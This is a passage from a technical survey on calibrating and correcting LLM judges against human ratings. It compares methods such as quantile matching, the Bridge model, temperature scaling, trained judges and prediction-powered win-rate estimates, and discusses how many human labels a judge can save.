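Four main judges (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) produced 62,621 scores. For each combination of judge, dataset and criterion, Subasic and colleagues set aside 30% of the responses for testing and fitted the maps to the rest. The table gives the median results for some of the 17 methods. The first row is calculated from the paper's percentage improvements.

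| Method | Average error (points) | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with score probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Weighted average of the nearest anchors | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Least-squares line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Line fitted to the distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.67 | 0.32 | 47% |
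| Median scaling | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

Quantile matching clearly gives the smallest distance. Isotonic regression slightly increased the distance compared with leaving the scores unchanged, as its narrower range would suggest. The methods differ much less in average error. Apart from the line fitted by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first six methods in the table that use a map are within 0.05 points of one another. The paper ranks quantile matching first overall, but its rankings contradict each other. For example, the Dawid–Skene method is second in one place and sixth in another.

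Quantile matching also has a lower average error than the least-squares line, which is surprising because restoring the full human spread normally increases error. One explanation is that Subasic and colleagues measure absolute error, which favours medians over averages. When people give most summaries a 5, a map that also gives mostly 5s will be exactly right most of the time, while a least-squares line might give 4.7. Another possible explanation is that quantile matching had more chances to score well. It updates its map after every anchor, so Subasic and colleagues could measure it at many points, while isotonic regression was measured only once, and a chart of the same results shows each method at its best point on the test data. With all the anchors, the gap was small, with an average error of 0.61 for quantile matching and 0.63 for the best method that fits its map only once.

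Calibration didn't change how well the judges ranked responses. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 before and after. Increasing maps can't change the order of responses except by creating ties, but Subasic and colleagues also found no change in ranking quality for methods that can reorder responses.

This limits another of their findings, that calibration lets smaller judges nearly catch up with larger ones. Before calibration, GPT-OSS-20b's average error was about 0.14 points higher than GPT-5's, and afterwards it was 0.02 points higher. But a judge can get a low error by giving scores near the human average, and a smaller judge that often picked the wrong response in a pair will still do so after calibration. The smallest models didn't catch up even on error, with Llama 3.2 1B's still 0.32 points higher than GPT-5's.

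A small number of anchors gave most of the benefit. Methods that fit their map once improved by only 4.3% when given all the available anchors instead of a tenth of them (roughly 60 to 170, judging by the size of the datasets). For methods that keep updating, Subasic and colleagues tried five automatic stopping rules, but stopping at a fixed 100 or 200 anchors worked better than any of them. Stopping at 200 gave about the same error as using every anchor, and stopping at 100 was about 2% worse.

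No method brought its average error on BiGGen Bench within 5% of 0.65, the average over all datasets for methods that fit once, regardless of the number of anchors. Calibration may still have improved on the raw scores. Subasic and colleagues attribute the failure to reach this threshold to the rubrics, which differ from prompt to prompt. That makes sense, since a 3 under a strict rubric and a 3 under a lenient one need different corrections, and a single map can only average them. Fitting a map for each rubric would need anchors for each rubric.

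Morandi describes a possible remedy, a hierarchical model that gives each rubric its own line but pulls the lines towards a common average. The pull is stronger for rubrics with fewer anchors, so even five anchors can help somewhat. Morandi tested the method on only one rubric, so it isn't clear how much the method would help.

### Where other studies disagree

Morandi's main test compared a straight line with a neural flow, a small neural network that can learn a map of almost any smooth shape. With 1,500 anchors, the flow had an average error of 0.320 points and the line had 0.359. Subasic and colleagues found no advantage for the flow. Both methods had a median error of 0.55, even with roughly 600 to 1,700 anchors for each map.

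The likely reason is that Morandi's judge was artificial. Morandi took GPT-4's scores for 1,700 answers as the target and created the judge's scores with a formula that lowered them, added noise and applied a curve that no straight line can undo. The flow did better because it could learn the curve. The judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.90 with the target, far higher than the 0.494 between real judges and human raters, so there was little noise to hide the curve. The experiment shows that a flexible map can help when the relationship is curved and the developer has many anchors, but not that real judges have such curves.

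Morandi also concludes that, with only 100 anchors, the line matches the shape of the distribution better than the flow does, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.031 compared with 0.058. That comparison uses a single random split of the data. Over 50 splits the line averaged 0.060, and Morandi didn't repeat the flow, so the difference could be chance. The result for the line alone is reliable. Its average error was 0.387 with 100 anchors and 0.384 with 1,500, so a developer who has chosen a straight line gains almost nothing from the extra labels.

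*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the poor result for isotonic regression. The researchers had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each, and compared the share of answers naming each emotion with the share of human raters who chose it. Isotonic regression brought the two closest for three of the four models. The divergence, which runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, fell from 0.558 to 0.491 for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 0.453 to 0.471 for Qwen3-8B.

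Inoshita and colleagues compared the split among raters on each comment. The best prediction of that split is an average, which isotonic regression estimates. Subasic and colleagues compared the overall distribution of scores, and averages are too close together to match it. None of these results concern a rating scale, because emotions have no order. The study by Inoshita and colleagues is closer to the problem of predicting how raters will divide on a response pair, and isotonic regression remains a reasonable choice for that problem.

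Which map looks best can depend on how agreement is measured. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the human score from a judge's checklist answers by regression, then applies quantile matching to restore the human distribution. It measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, leaving out quantile matching lowered kappa on all four datasets, for example from 0.708 to 0.657 on student essays.

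Quantile matching normally increases squared error after a regression, yet it raises kappa. If the judge and the human raters have the same average score, and the judge's standard deviation is s times the human one, then

kappa = 2rs / (1 + s²)

For a given correlation r, kappa is highest when s, the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to that of the human scores, is 1. With r = 0.5, regression predictions have s = 0.5 and a kappa of 0.40, and stretching them to the full human spread raises kappa to 0.50. However, the unstretched predictions have lower squared error. A developer should therefore choose the target first, then the measure, and then the map.

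Hong and colleagues also tested whether calibration can make up for a weak judge. They applied the same regression and quantile matching, with 200 human scores, to a judge that read the rubric and gave a number. Its kappa on the essays rose from 0.458 to 0.541, well short of the 0.708 that the checklist judge reached with the same calibration. Using 100 human scores instead of 200 made no difference to the simple judge, so improving it further would require better grading rather than more human scores.

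Training a judge can have the same limit. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human scores for medical advice. Training raised the spread of the models' scores from 32% to 107% of the spread of the human scores, but their average correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

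## Predicting human preferences pair by pair

Applying an increasing function to a judge's scores preserves their order, so it can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong response. Correcting that mistake requires either more information, such as the lengths of the two responses, or further training of the judge. Several methods use one or the other to predict how human raters would vote on a particular pair.

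### Correcting for features of the responses

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model called Bridge, which predicts a human verdict from the judge's verdict and from features of the two responses. It gives each pair a hidden preference score Z, which is positive when people tend to prefer answer B and negative when they tend to prefer answer A. Two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, turn this score into probabilities:

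P(A wins) = σ(c₁ − Z)

P(tie) = σ(c₂ − Z) − σ(c₁ − Z)

P(B wins) = 1 − σ(c₂ − Z)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, each answer in an evenly matched pair (Z = 0) has a 38% chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is 24%.

The judge has its own hidden score and thresholds. If its thresholds are −0.1 and 0.1, it calls a tie on only 5% of evenly matched pairs. If both thresholds are too low, it favours the answer shown second. Bridge can therefore correct a judge's tie rate and average position bias even without any features of the responses.

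The features come in through the link between the two hidden scores:

Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of answer B, such as its length, minus the same feature of answer A. A negative γ means that the judge rewards the feature less than people do.

Nobody can observe either hidden score, so Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model in three steps:

1. Find the judge's probabilities for "A wins", "tie" and "B wins" on each pair. For GPT models, they read these from the token probabilities. For open models, which reasoned before answering, they drew 50 verdicts per pair and counted them. They add 0.01 to each probability and rescale, so that none is zero.
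2. Find the judge's thresholds and a value of Z_judge for each pair that reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible.
3. Find the human thresholds, β and the γ values that make the human labels most likely, with Z_human = (Z_judge − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β.

After that, the model can predict the human verdict on new pairs from the judge's output and the features alone.

A developer who wants the right tie rate should keep the probabilities of all three verdicts for each pair. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, a tie is never the most likely verdict, so keeping only the most likely verdict would remove every tie. Averaging the tie probabilities over all pairs gives the predicted tie rate.

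### A pair where length reverses the verdict

Suppose GPT-4o-mini compares the two answers about freezing rice and slightly prefers the shorter one, B, with a Z_judge of 0.6. On Chatbot Arena, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of −1.02 for this judge per standard deviation of the length difference. If B is one standard deviation shorter than A, x = −1, and the judge has added −1.02 × −1 = 1.02 to B's score for being short. Assuming β is 1, the human score is 0.6 − 1.02 = −0.42, which favours A.

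The table gives the predicted human verdicts with and without the length correction, using human thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5.

| | Z_human | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the length correction | 0.60 | 25.0% | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| With the length correction | −0.42 | 48.0% | 23.5% | 28.5% |

The correction helps the longer answer, although developers often assume that judges overrate long answers. The benchmark AlpacaEval, for example, has a version that adjusts its results for length. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences. If people like long answers even more than the judge does, penalising length moves the judge further from their preferences.

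### What the estimated differences mean

Maia Polo and colleagues began with 47 features, including word count, sentiment and creativity, and merged those that were closely correlated. They tested six judges on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, treating "both are bad" votes as ties. These three features differed significantly for all six judges:

| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
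|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

Taken at face value, the coefficients indicate that people reward length and creativity more than the judges do, while the judges reward bold text more. The judges' profiles are also very similar. For every judge, the length coefficient is 1.5 to 1.7 times the creativity coefficient. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges inherited the same biases from similar training.

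Random error in the judges could produce the same pattern. Bridge assumes that Z_judge follows the formula with no noise. In a simplified, linear version of the model, suppose that the human score has a correlation of 0.5 with length, and that the judge's score is the human score plus random error of equal variance. This judge has no length bias, but the fit gives it a length coefficient of −0.67. If the variance of the error is three times as large, the coefficient is −2.0. This happens because length helps predict what people like, and the fit relies on it more when the judge's score is less informative. All the coefficients grow in proportion to the variance of the error, so weak judges would have the same profile as strong ones, but with larger coefficients.

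If this is the explanation, length can still improve the predictions because it adds information that the judge's score lacks. But the coefficients would not show that the judges dislike long answers.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested whether Bridge can recover a known bias. They used GPT-4o-mini as both the human raters and the judge, then lowered the judge's scores by one unit for each unit of a formatting feature. The coefficient for bold and italic text fell from −0.26 to −1.26, as it should. However, the algebra guarantees this result, and the test doesn't cover a noisy judge. In a harder test, they told the judge to mark down answers with headers. The coefficient for headers was −1.01, but the one for lists, which the instruction didn't mention, was −3.06. Developers should therefore be careful about naming the cause of a difference when features tend to occur together.

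### How many labels Bridge needs

Maia Polo and colleagues tested whether a few human labels are enough by fitting Bridge, without any features, to between 20 and 320 of them. They used Chatbot Arena pairs and 2,780 single scores from BigGen Bench, and averaged the results over the six judges. Bridge improved on the raw judge in accuracy, calibration and the probability it gave to the actual human labels. A plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities did too. Bridge's clearest advantage over the regression was on BigGen Bench, so the case for its extra structure is weaker for pairs. Putting up to 80 labelled examples in the judge's prompt helped much less, although they tried this with only one judge and one split of the data.

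The version without features produced most of the gain in prediction, and adding features improved the predictions further. Features also need far more data. When Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena analysis on a random tenth of the data (at most 500 pairs), they detected only 8% of the differences that were significant in the full set, compared with 46% when they used half the data. A developer with 200 labels should probably fit only the thresholds and β, or add a single feature chosen in advance.

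The differences may also depend on the type of prompt. None were statistically significant on technical prompts, though this subset was smaller and so harder to draw conclusions from.

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, train regressions that predict the human score from the judge's score and its written rationale. This method can break ties, because two responses with the same raw score can get different corrected scores if the judge described them differently.

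### Temperature scaling

A judge that names the better response often gives its choice too high a probability. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds by a single number, T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred. The odds are 9 to 1, so the log-odds are 2.20. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and a probability of 75%. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The developer picks the T that makes the human votes in an anchor set most likely.

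Temperature scaling never changes the winner, because dividing the log-odds by a positive temperature T doesn't change their sign. This holds even if the developer averages the probabilities from both presentation orders. Answer A wins the average only if its log-odds in the two orders add up to more than zero, and dividing both by T doesn't change the sign of the sum.

A related method, batch calibration, can change the winner without any human labels. It divides the judge's probability for each position by that position's average over many pairs, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a judge gives the first answer 60% on average but 55% in a particular pair. Dividing gives 0.55/0.60 for the first answer and 0.45/0.40 for the second, which rescale to about 45% and 55%, so the second answer wins. Contextual calibration is similar but estimates the bias by giving the judge "N/A" in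 place of real content.

### Training a judge on vote shares

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained judges to write down the probability that raters would prefer answer B. They tried two training methods, each limited to 50,000 votes.

The supervised version used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. If seven of the ten votes went to B, the judge learned to write 0.7. In some runs, it also learned to write its reasoning first.

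The reinforcement learning version used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The judge wrote 32 answers for each pair, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward came from the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the judge wrote, and y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. An answer without a readable probability got a reward of zero.

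A single vote is always 0 or 1, but this reward still teaches the judge to report the share. If a share q of raters prefers B, the average reward for writing p is

q × [1 − (p − 1)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the judge's answer, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. For example, suppose 70% of raters prefer B.

| Judge writes | Reward if the vote goes to B (70%) | Reward if it goes to A (30%) | Average reward |
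|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

If the reward were 1 for naming the right winner, the judge would do best by always naming the majority's choice, and the reward would not encourage it to report how divided the raters were. Reporting different shares for the same pair also lowers the average Brier reward, so the best policy is to give the true share of raters who prefer a response every time.

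Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In theory it has the same optimum, except for shares very close to 0 or 1, but it did worse in practice. They think the heavy penalties made training less stable.

### Results for Gemma-2-9B

Li and colleagues tested the judges on about 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. The squared error compares the judge's probability with the share of votes, while the calibration error and Brier score compare it with the majority vote.

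| Method | Squared error | Agreement with majority | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw A/B probabilities | 0.1162 | 80.7% | 0.1285 | 0.1416 |
| Batch calibration | 0.1153 | 81.0% | 0.1255 | 0.1406 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.1384 | 77.5% | 0.1598 | 0.1728 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 80.7% | 0.0827 | 0.1224 |
| Supervised training | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.0972 | 0.1257 |
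| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 0.0879 | 0.0946 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.0934 | 85.5% | 0.1141 | 0.1173 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward had the lowest squared error, but temperature scaling, which fits only one number, achieved 81% of the same reduction. Temperature scaling also had a lower squared error than supervised training, and it had the lowest calibration error, though by a small margin. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that their methods beat these simpler ones on every measure.

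Training helped most in choosing the winner, raising agreement with the majority from 80.7% to 87.1%. Temperature scaling can't improve this agreement. For a weaker judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, training raised agreement from 73.8% to 85.8% and reduced squared error from 0.1775 to 0.0893, compared with 0.1173 for temperature scaling.

Training also reduced position bias. Li and colleagues showed the models every training pair in both orders, with the label reversed to match. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders on 79.6% of pairs before training and 89.3% after, and Qwen's share rose from 65.3% to 90.1%. Temperature scaling left Gemma's share at 79.6%. It brought the probabilities from the two orders closer together, but only by moving all of them towards 50%.

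Training on one vote for each of 50,000 pairs worked better than training on ten votes for each of 5,000. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of pairs. Reinforcement learning also did worse on the smaller set, even with all ten votes per pair, which supports their explanation. Developers should therefore spread training votes over many pairs, but they still need several votes per pair in the test set to measure how much raters disagree.

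### Simulated raters and a human test

All the votes in these results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people. For each vote, the model played one of seven characters, such as a safety advocate, a creative critic or a "concision champion". The researchers gave an "everyday user" four times the weight of each of the others, so about 40% of the votes came from that character. The results show that a judge can learn how one model's verdicts vary under seven sets of instructions, but people may disagree for reasons that are harder to predict.

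Li and colleagues ran a separate test on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs that three human experts labelled. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the experts' majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 and 65.1% for JudgeLM-7B, an earlier judge trained on 100,000 examples.

The advantage nearly disappears on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here gives equal weight to A wins, B wins and ties. It was 0.622 for the trained judge, 0.618 for GPT-4 and 0.619 for JudgeLM. The trained judge probably did better on pairs with a clear winner and worse on ties. The comparison leaves out Gemma before training and Gemma with temperature scaling, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement with people came from the training.

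A smaller test used human votes on 900 Chatbot Arena prompts answered by two versions of Gemma. People preferred the older version 43.4% of the time, and the closest of the trained Qwen judges predicted 36.6%. A judge can learn to predict simulated votes well and still miss a human win rate by several points.

### Training on human preferences

Ai and colleagues trained a judge on human votes from the start. Their benchmark, LLMAdBench, has 258 conversations, each with four versions of the same answer that place the same advertisement in different positions. People compared the versions in pairs on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie. They did this once with the advertisements labelled as sponsored and once without the labels, giving 18,576 judgments in total.

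Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the verdict a person gave more likely and the other verdicts less likely. They compared the trained model with the eight untrained frontier judges from their test of position bias and with a majority vote of all eight.

| Judge | Accuracy, labelled ads | Accuracy, unlabelled ads |
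|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best single frontier judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Vote of eight frontier judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Voting over eight judges was no better than using the best one. A vote cancels mistakes that differ between judges, but nearly all of these judges made the same mistake. They gave their highest overall preference to advertisements at the end of the answer, while people preferred unlabelled advertisements late in the answer but before the end. Mukherjee and colleagues observed the same limit in their study of Indian languages, where adding judges brought the average closer to what the judges shared rather than to the human scores.

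Much of the trained judge's advantage came from ties. With unlabelled advertisements, these were the shares of each human verdict that the judges predicted correctly:

| Human verdict | GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A better | 55.0% | 49.6% |
| B better | 65.1% | 63.3% |
| Tie | 3.3% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.4 did better when people had a preference. These figures and the overall accuracies imply that people called ties about 17% of the time, and GPT-5.4 missed nearly all of those, even though it was prompted to choose a tie when uncertain. On overall preference, it chose a tie in less than 1% of comparisons. Bridge's thresholds address this problem, so a few hundred labels might have closed some of the gap without training, though Ai and colleagues didn't test that.

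The result may also be specific to advertisements. There are only four positions, so a judge could gain a lot by learning which one people favour on each question, without reading the conversation closely. The leaderboard doesn't include such a simple rule. The test set is also small. Its roughly 3,700 predictions per condition come from about 52 conversations and appear to count each comparison in both orders, so the 2.7-point lead over the vote on labelled advertisements is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.004 suggests. The 5.3-point lead on unlabelled ones is more convincing.

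### Matching the full spread of labels

On a scale with more than two options, raters can also differ in how strongly they prefer an answer. Steindl and colleagues (2026) developed NAPHA, a correction that adjusts a judge's output probabilities towards the spread of raters' labels, taking into account how uncertain the judge is. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) tested NAPHA alongside other corrections and their own method.

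Lyu and colleagues' method adds a small correction to the judge's activations at one layer, and the remaining layers turn the corrected activations into new probabilities. A linear model predicts the correction for each item from the activations and the judge's original ratings. The linear model is trained on individual human ratings but needs none for new items.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of coding answers from HelpSteer3, and its average over 14 sets of ratings, most of them for single items. The results are Jensen–Shannon distances between the judge's probabilities and the raters' labels. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 0.83.

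| Method | HelpSteer3 pairs | Average of 14 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.608 | 0.476 |
| NAPHA | 0.600 | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, using log-probabilities | 0.582 | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.576 | 0.377 |
| Correction to activations | 0.546 | 0.352 |

NAPHA did better than temperature scaling but worse than Dirichlet calibration, an older method that fits weights to the judge's log-probabilities. Researchers with a competing method ran this comparison, and they may have tuned NAPHA less carefully than Steindl and colleagues would have.

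Every method helped less on the pairs than it did on average across all 14 sets. The best one reduced the distance by 15% on HelpSteer3, compared with 38% overall. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable when few people rate each item. For example, if raters are evenly split between two labels but only three vote on an item, even a judge that gives 50% to each label has an average distance of about 0.21.

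Correcting the activations also raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579, so it changed the order of items as well as the spread of their scores. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead fine-tunes the whole judge to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution of ratings and the human one. When Lyu and colleagues reproduced this method, it matched the human ratings more closely than their own method did, but it required training about 88 times as many parameters.

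### Cost, data and refitting

| Method | Human labels used in the studies | Access to the judge | Can it change the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | An anchor set for fitting one number | Probabilities | No |
| Bridge, thresholds only | 20–320 | Probabilities or repeated verdicts | Only by correcting position bias or ties |
| Bridge with features | Up to 5,000 | Probabilities or repeated verdicts | Yes |
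| Preference training, as in LLMAdBench | About 7,400 per condition | Model weights | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 50,000 (simulated) | Model weights | Yes |

Labels are usually the main expense. At about $0.20 for a minute of a crowdworker's time, 320 one-minute comparisons cost $64 and 50,000 cost $10,000. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, as in GDPval, 320 take eight 40-hour weeks, and 50,000 are infeasible. Computing can cost much less. Ai and colleagues trained their judge on a single GPU, and most of the improvement came in the first two of five passes through the data.

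Bridge can become expensive if the judge reasons before answering and the developer has to estimate its probabilities from repeated verdicts. At 50 verdicts per pair, 320 anchor pairs take 16,000 calls, and each new pair takes another 50. Reading the probabilities directly takes one call per pair, but many commercial models don't provide them.

A simple correction is worth trying before training a judge. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reached this conclusion for models that rate the severity of cyberbullying in single comments. Calibration recovered most of the distribution of human labels, and retraining on that distribution closed only about a tenth of the remaining gap. But that study was about matching the distribution of labels. Training can help much more when a judge often picks the wrong winner, as untrained Qwen-2.5-7B did.

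A developer who switches to a new judge has to fit the correction again, because the new model has its own thresholds, biases and overconfidence. They can reuse the human labels, so they only have to run the new judge on the same anchor pairs and repeat the fit. A provider can also update a commercial model without changing its name, so it is worth rerunning some of the anchor pairs regularly. A judge that the developer has trained doesn't change until they replace it, but moving to a better base model means training again.

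New human labels are necessary when the responses or the raters change. A length correction fitted to short chatbot answers may be wrong for long reports, and a correction fitted to crowdworkers may be wrong for experts, as it would be for the two panels Narayanan compared.

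## Estimating win rates with a judge and a few human labels

A developer can correct a win rate without correcting the judge's verdict on every pair. The judge's mistakes in favour of model A cancel out its mistakes in favour of model B, so only the difference between the two affects the win rate. Human labels on a random sample of pairs are enough to estimate that difference.

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and prefers A in 62% of the pairs. Human raters label a random 400 of these pairs. On those 400, the judge prefers A in 64% and the raters prefer A in 57%, so the judge overstates A's win rate by about 7 points. The developer adds the human-minus-judge difference to the judge's rate on all pairs:

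corrected win rate = 62% + (57% − 64%) = 55%

This also works if the developer counts each tie as half a win.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general method, which also covers quantiles and regression coefficients. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older formula from survey sampling. The method doesn't require an accurate judge, because a worse judge only widens the margin of error. But the labelled pairs have to be a random sample of all the pairs the developer cares about, and the judge can't have been trained on the labelled ones.

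The same calculation can estimate a human score distribution. Suppose a judge gives 80% of all responses a 3 or lower. On the labelled responses, the judge gives 78% a 3 or lower, and the raters give 60% a 3 or lower. The estimated share of all responses that raters would score 3 or lower is 80% + (60% − 78%) = 62%. Repeating this for each score gives an estimate of the whole distribution, but it doesn't show which responses would get which score.

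### The margin of error

The standard error of the corrected win rate is roughly

√(variance of (human − judge) / labelled pairs + variance of judge / all pairs)

If the judge and the raters agree on 75% of pairs, the difference between their verdicts is 0 on those pairs and +1 or −1 on the rest. The variance of the difference is 0.25 − 0.07² = 0.245, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The 400 human labels alone give the same standard error, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts do not make the estimate more precise. With 90% agreement, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

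Giving the judge a smaller weight, λ, recovers some of the benefit:

corrected win rate = human rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs)

The estimate is the original correction when λ is 1 and uses only the human labels when λ is 0. The best λ is close to the slope of the least-squares line that predicts human verdicts from the judge's.

| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error (points) |
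|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 57% | 2.5 |
| 75% agreement, λ = 1 | 55% | 2.5 |
| 75% agreement, λ = 0.5 | 56% | 2.2 |
| 90% agreement, λ = 1 | 55% | 1.6 |
| 90% agreement, λ = 0.83 | 55.3% | 1.5 |

With the best weight, the estimate is as precise as one from about 520 human labels at 75% agreement and about 1,040 at 90%. The developer has to estimate the weight from the same labels, which is unreliable when there are few of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that adjusts for this and gives no results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

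Without a correction, the judge's 62% would have a standard error of only 0.5 points, which doesn't account for the judge's bias. Landesberg and Narayan found that confidence intervals calculated from raw judge scores never contained the true value. High agreement with people doesn't remove the problem. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false positive peaked at "almost perfect" agreement for many agreement measures. One likely reason is that a small bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when there is little noise.

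Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested corrections to judge-based win rates on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) as the labelled set. For three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, the uncorrected 90% intervals did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits. The intervals from the correction with a tuned weight contained it about 90% of the time.

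However, its intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval at most 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have improved precision. Both judges predicted these votes poorly, and Chen, Lu and colleagues didn't include human labels alone in the comparison.

They also tested a rival correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. It estimates how often the judge picks A when people pick A, and how often it picks B when people pick B, then solves for the win rate. In the example with 75% agreement, these rates are 84% and 63%, and the corrected win rate is

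(0.62 + 0.63 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.63 − 1) = 53%

The denominator is close to zero when the judge is weak, so small errors in the two rates become large errors in the result. On the Arena votes, the intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless.

### How many human labels a judge can save

More judge verdicts can't make up for too few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

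1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The proof covers any unbiased estimate from win-or-lose verdicts, if the developer picks the labelled items at random and uses no other information about them. In the example, ρ² is 0.24 at 75% agreement and 0.64 at 90%, so the limits are 1.3 and 2.8 times the labels.

Their best-known result is that a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. It applies when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task, which for a win rate means winning the comparison. The condition fits a strong model on a test with right answers, but not a comparison of two closely matched models. If A wins 57% of pairs, the limit doesn't apply to a judge with more than 57% agreement, so the judge with 90% agreement can more than double the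 effective number of labels.

How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. If A wins 90% of pairs, a judge that always picks A agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that also agrees 90% of the time, but makes equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, has a ρ² of only 0.20, which makes the human labels as useful as 1.25 times as many labels without the judge.

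For two evenly matched models and a judge that favours neither, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The judge therefore needs more than 85% agreement to double the effective number of human labels, and few judges come close on human preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports 68.3% agreement on 39,716 Arena comparisons without ties, which implies a ρ² of about 0.13. Disagreement between raters also limits how many labels a judge can save. Experts in GDPval agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and a judge that agreed with them as often would have a ρ² of about 0.18.

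In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used real votes to measure ρ², the share of human labels that a judge saves. They averaged it over model pairs with at least 100 votes.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-8B, a small reward model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B after fine-tuning | 24.8% | 12.6% |

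Skywork-8B was fine-tuned on existing votes, excluding every comparison that involved the model under test. The higher saving therefore carried over to a model absent from the judge's training data, which helps developers who already have votes on older models.

Dorner and colleagues got much higher figures for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, with some models coming close to the factor of two, probably mainly because they pooled each model's comparisons with all its opponents. A judge can then raise its correlation by recognising which opponents are weak, but this doesn't help it compare two particular models. Zhou and colleagues' figures are a better guide for a developer who wants one win rate.

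Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. GPT-4 fails this test on both datasets. The rule seems too strict when labels are expensive. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, saving 12% of 400 labels (48 labels) saves about 48 hours of work.

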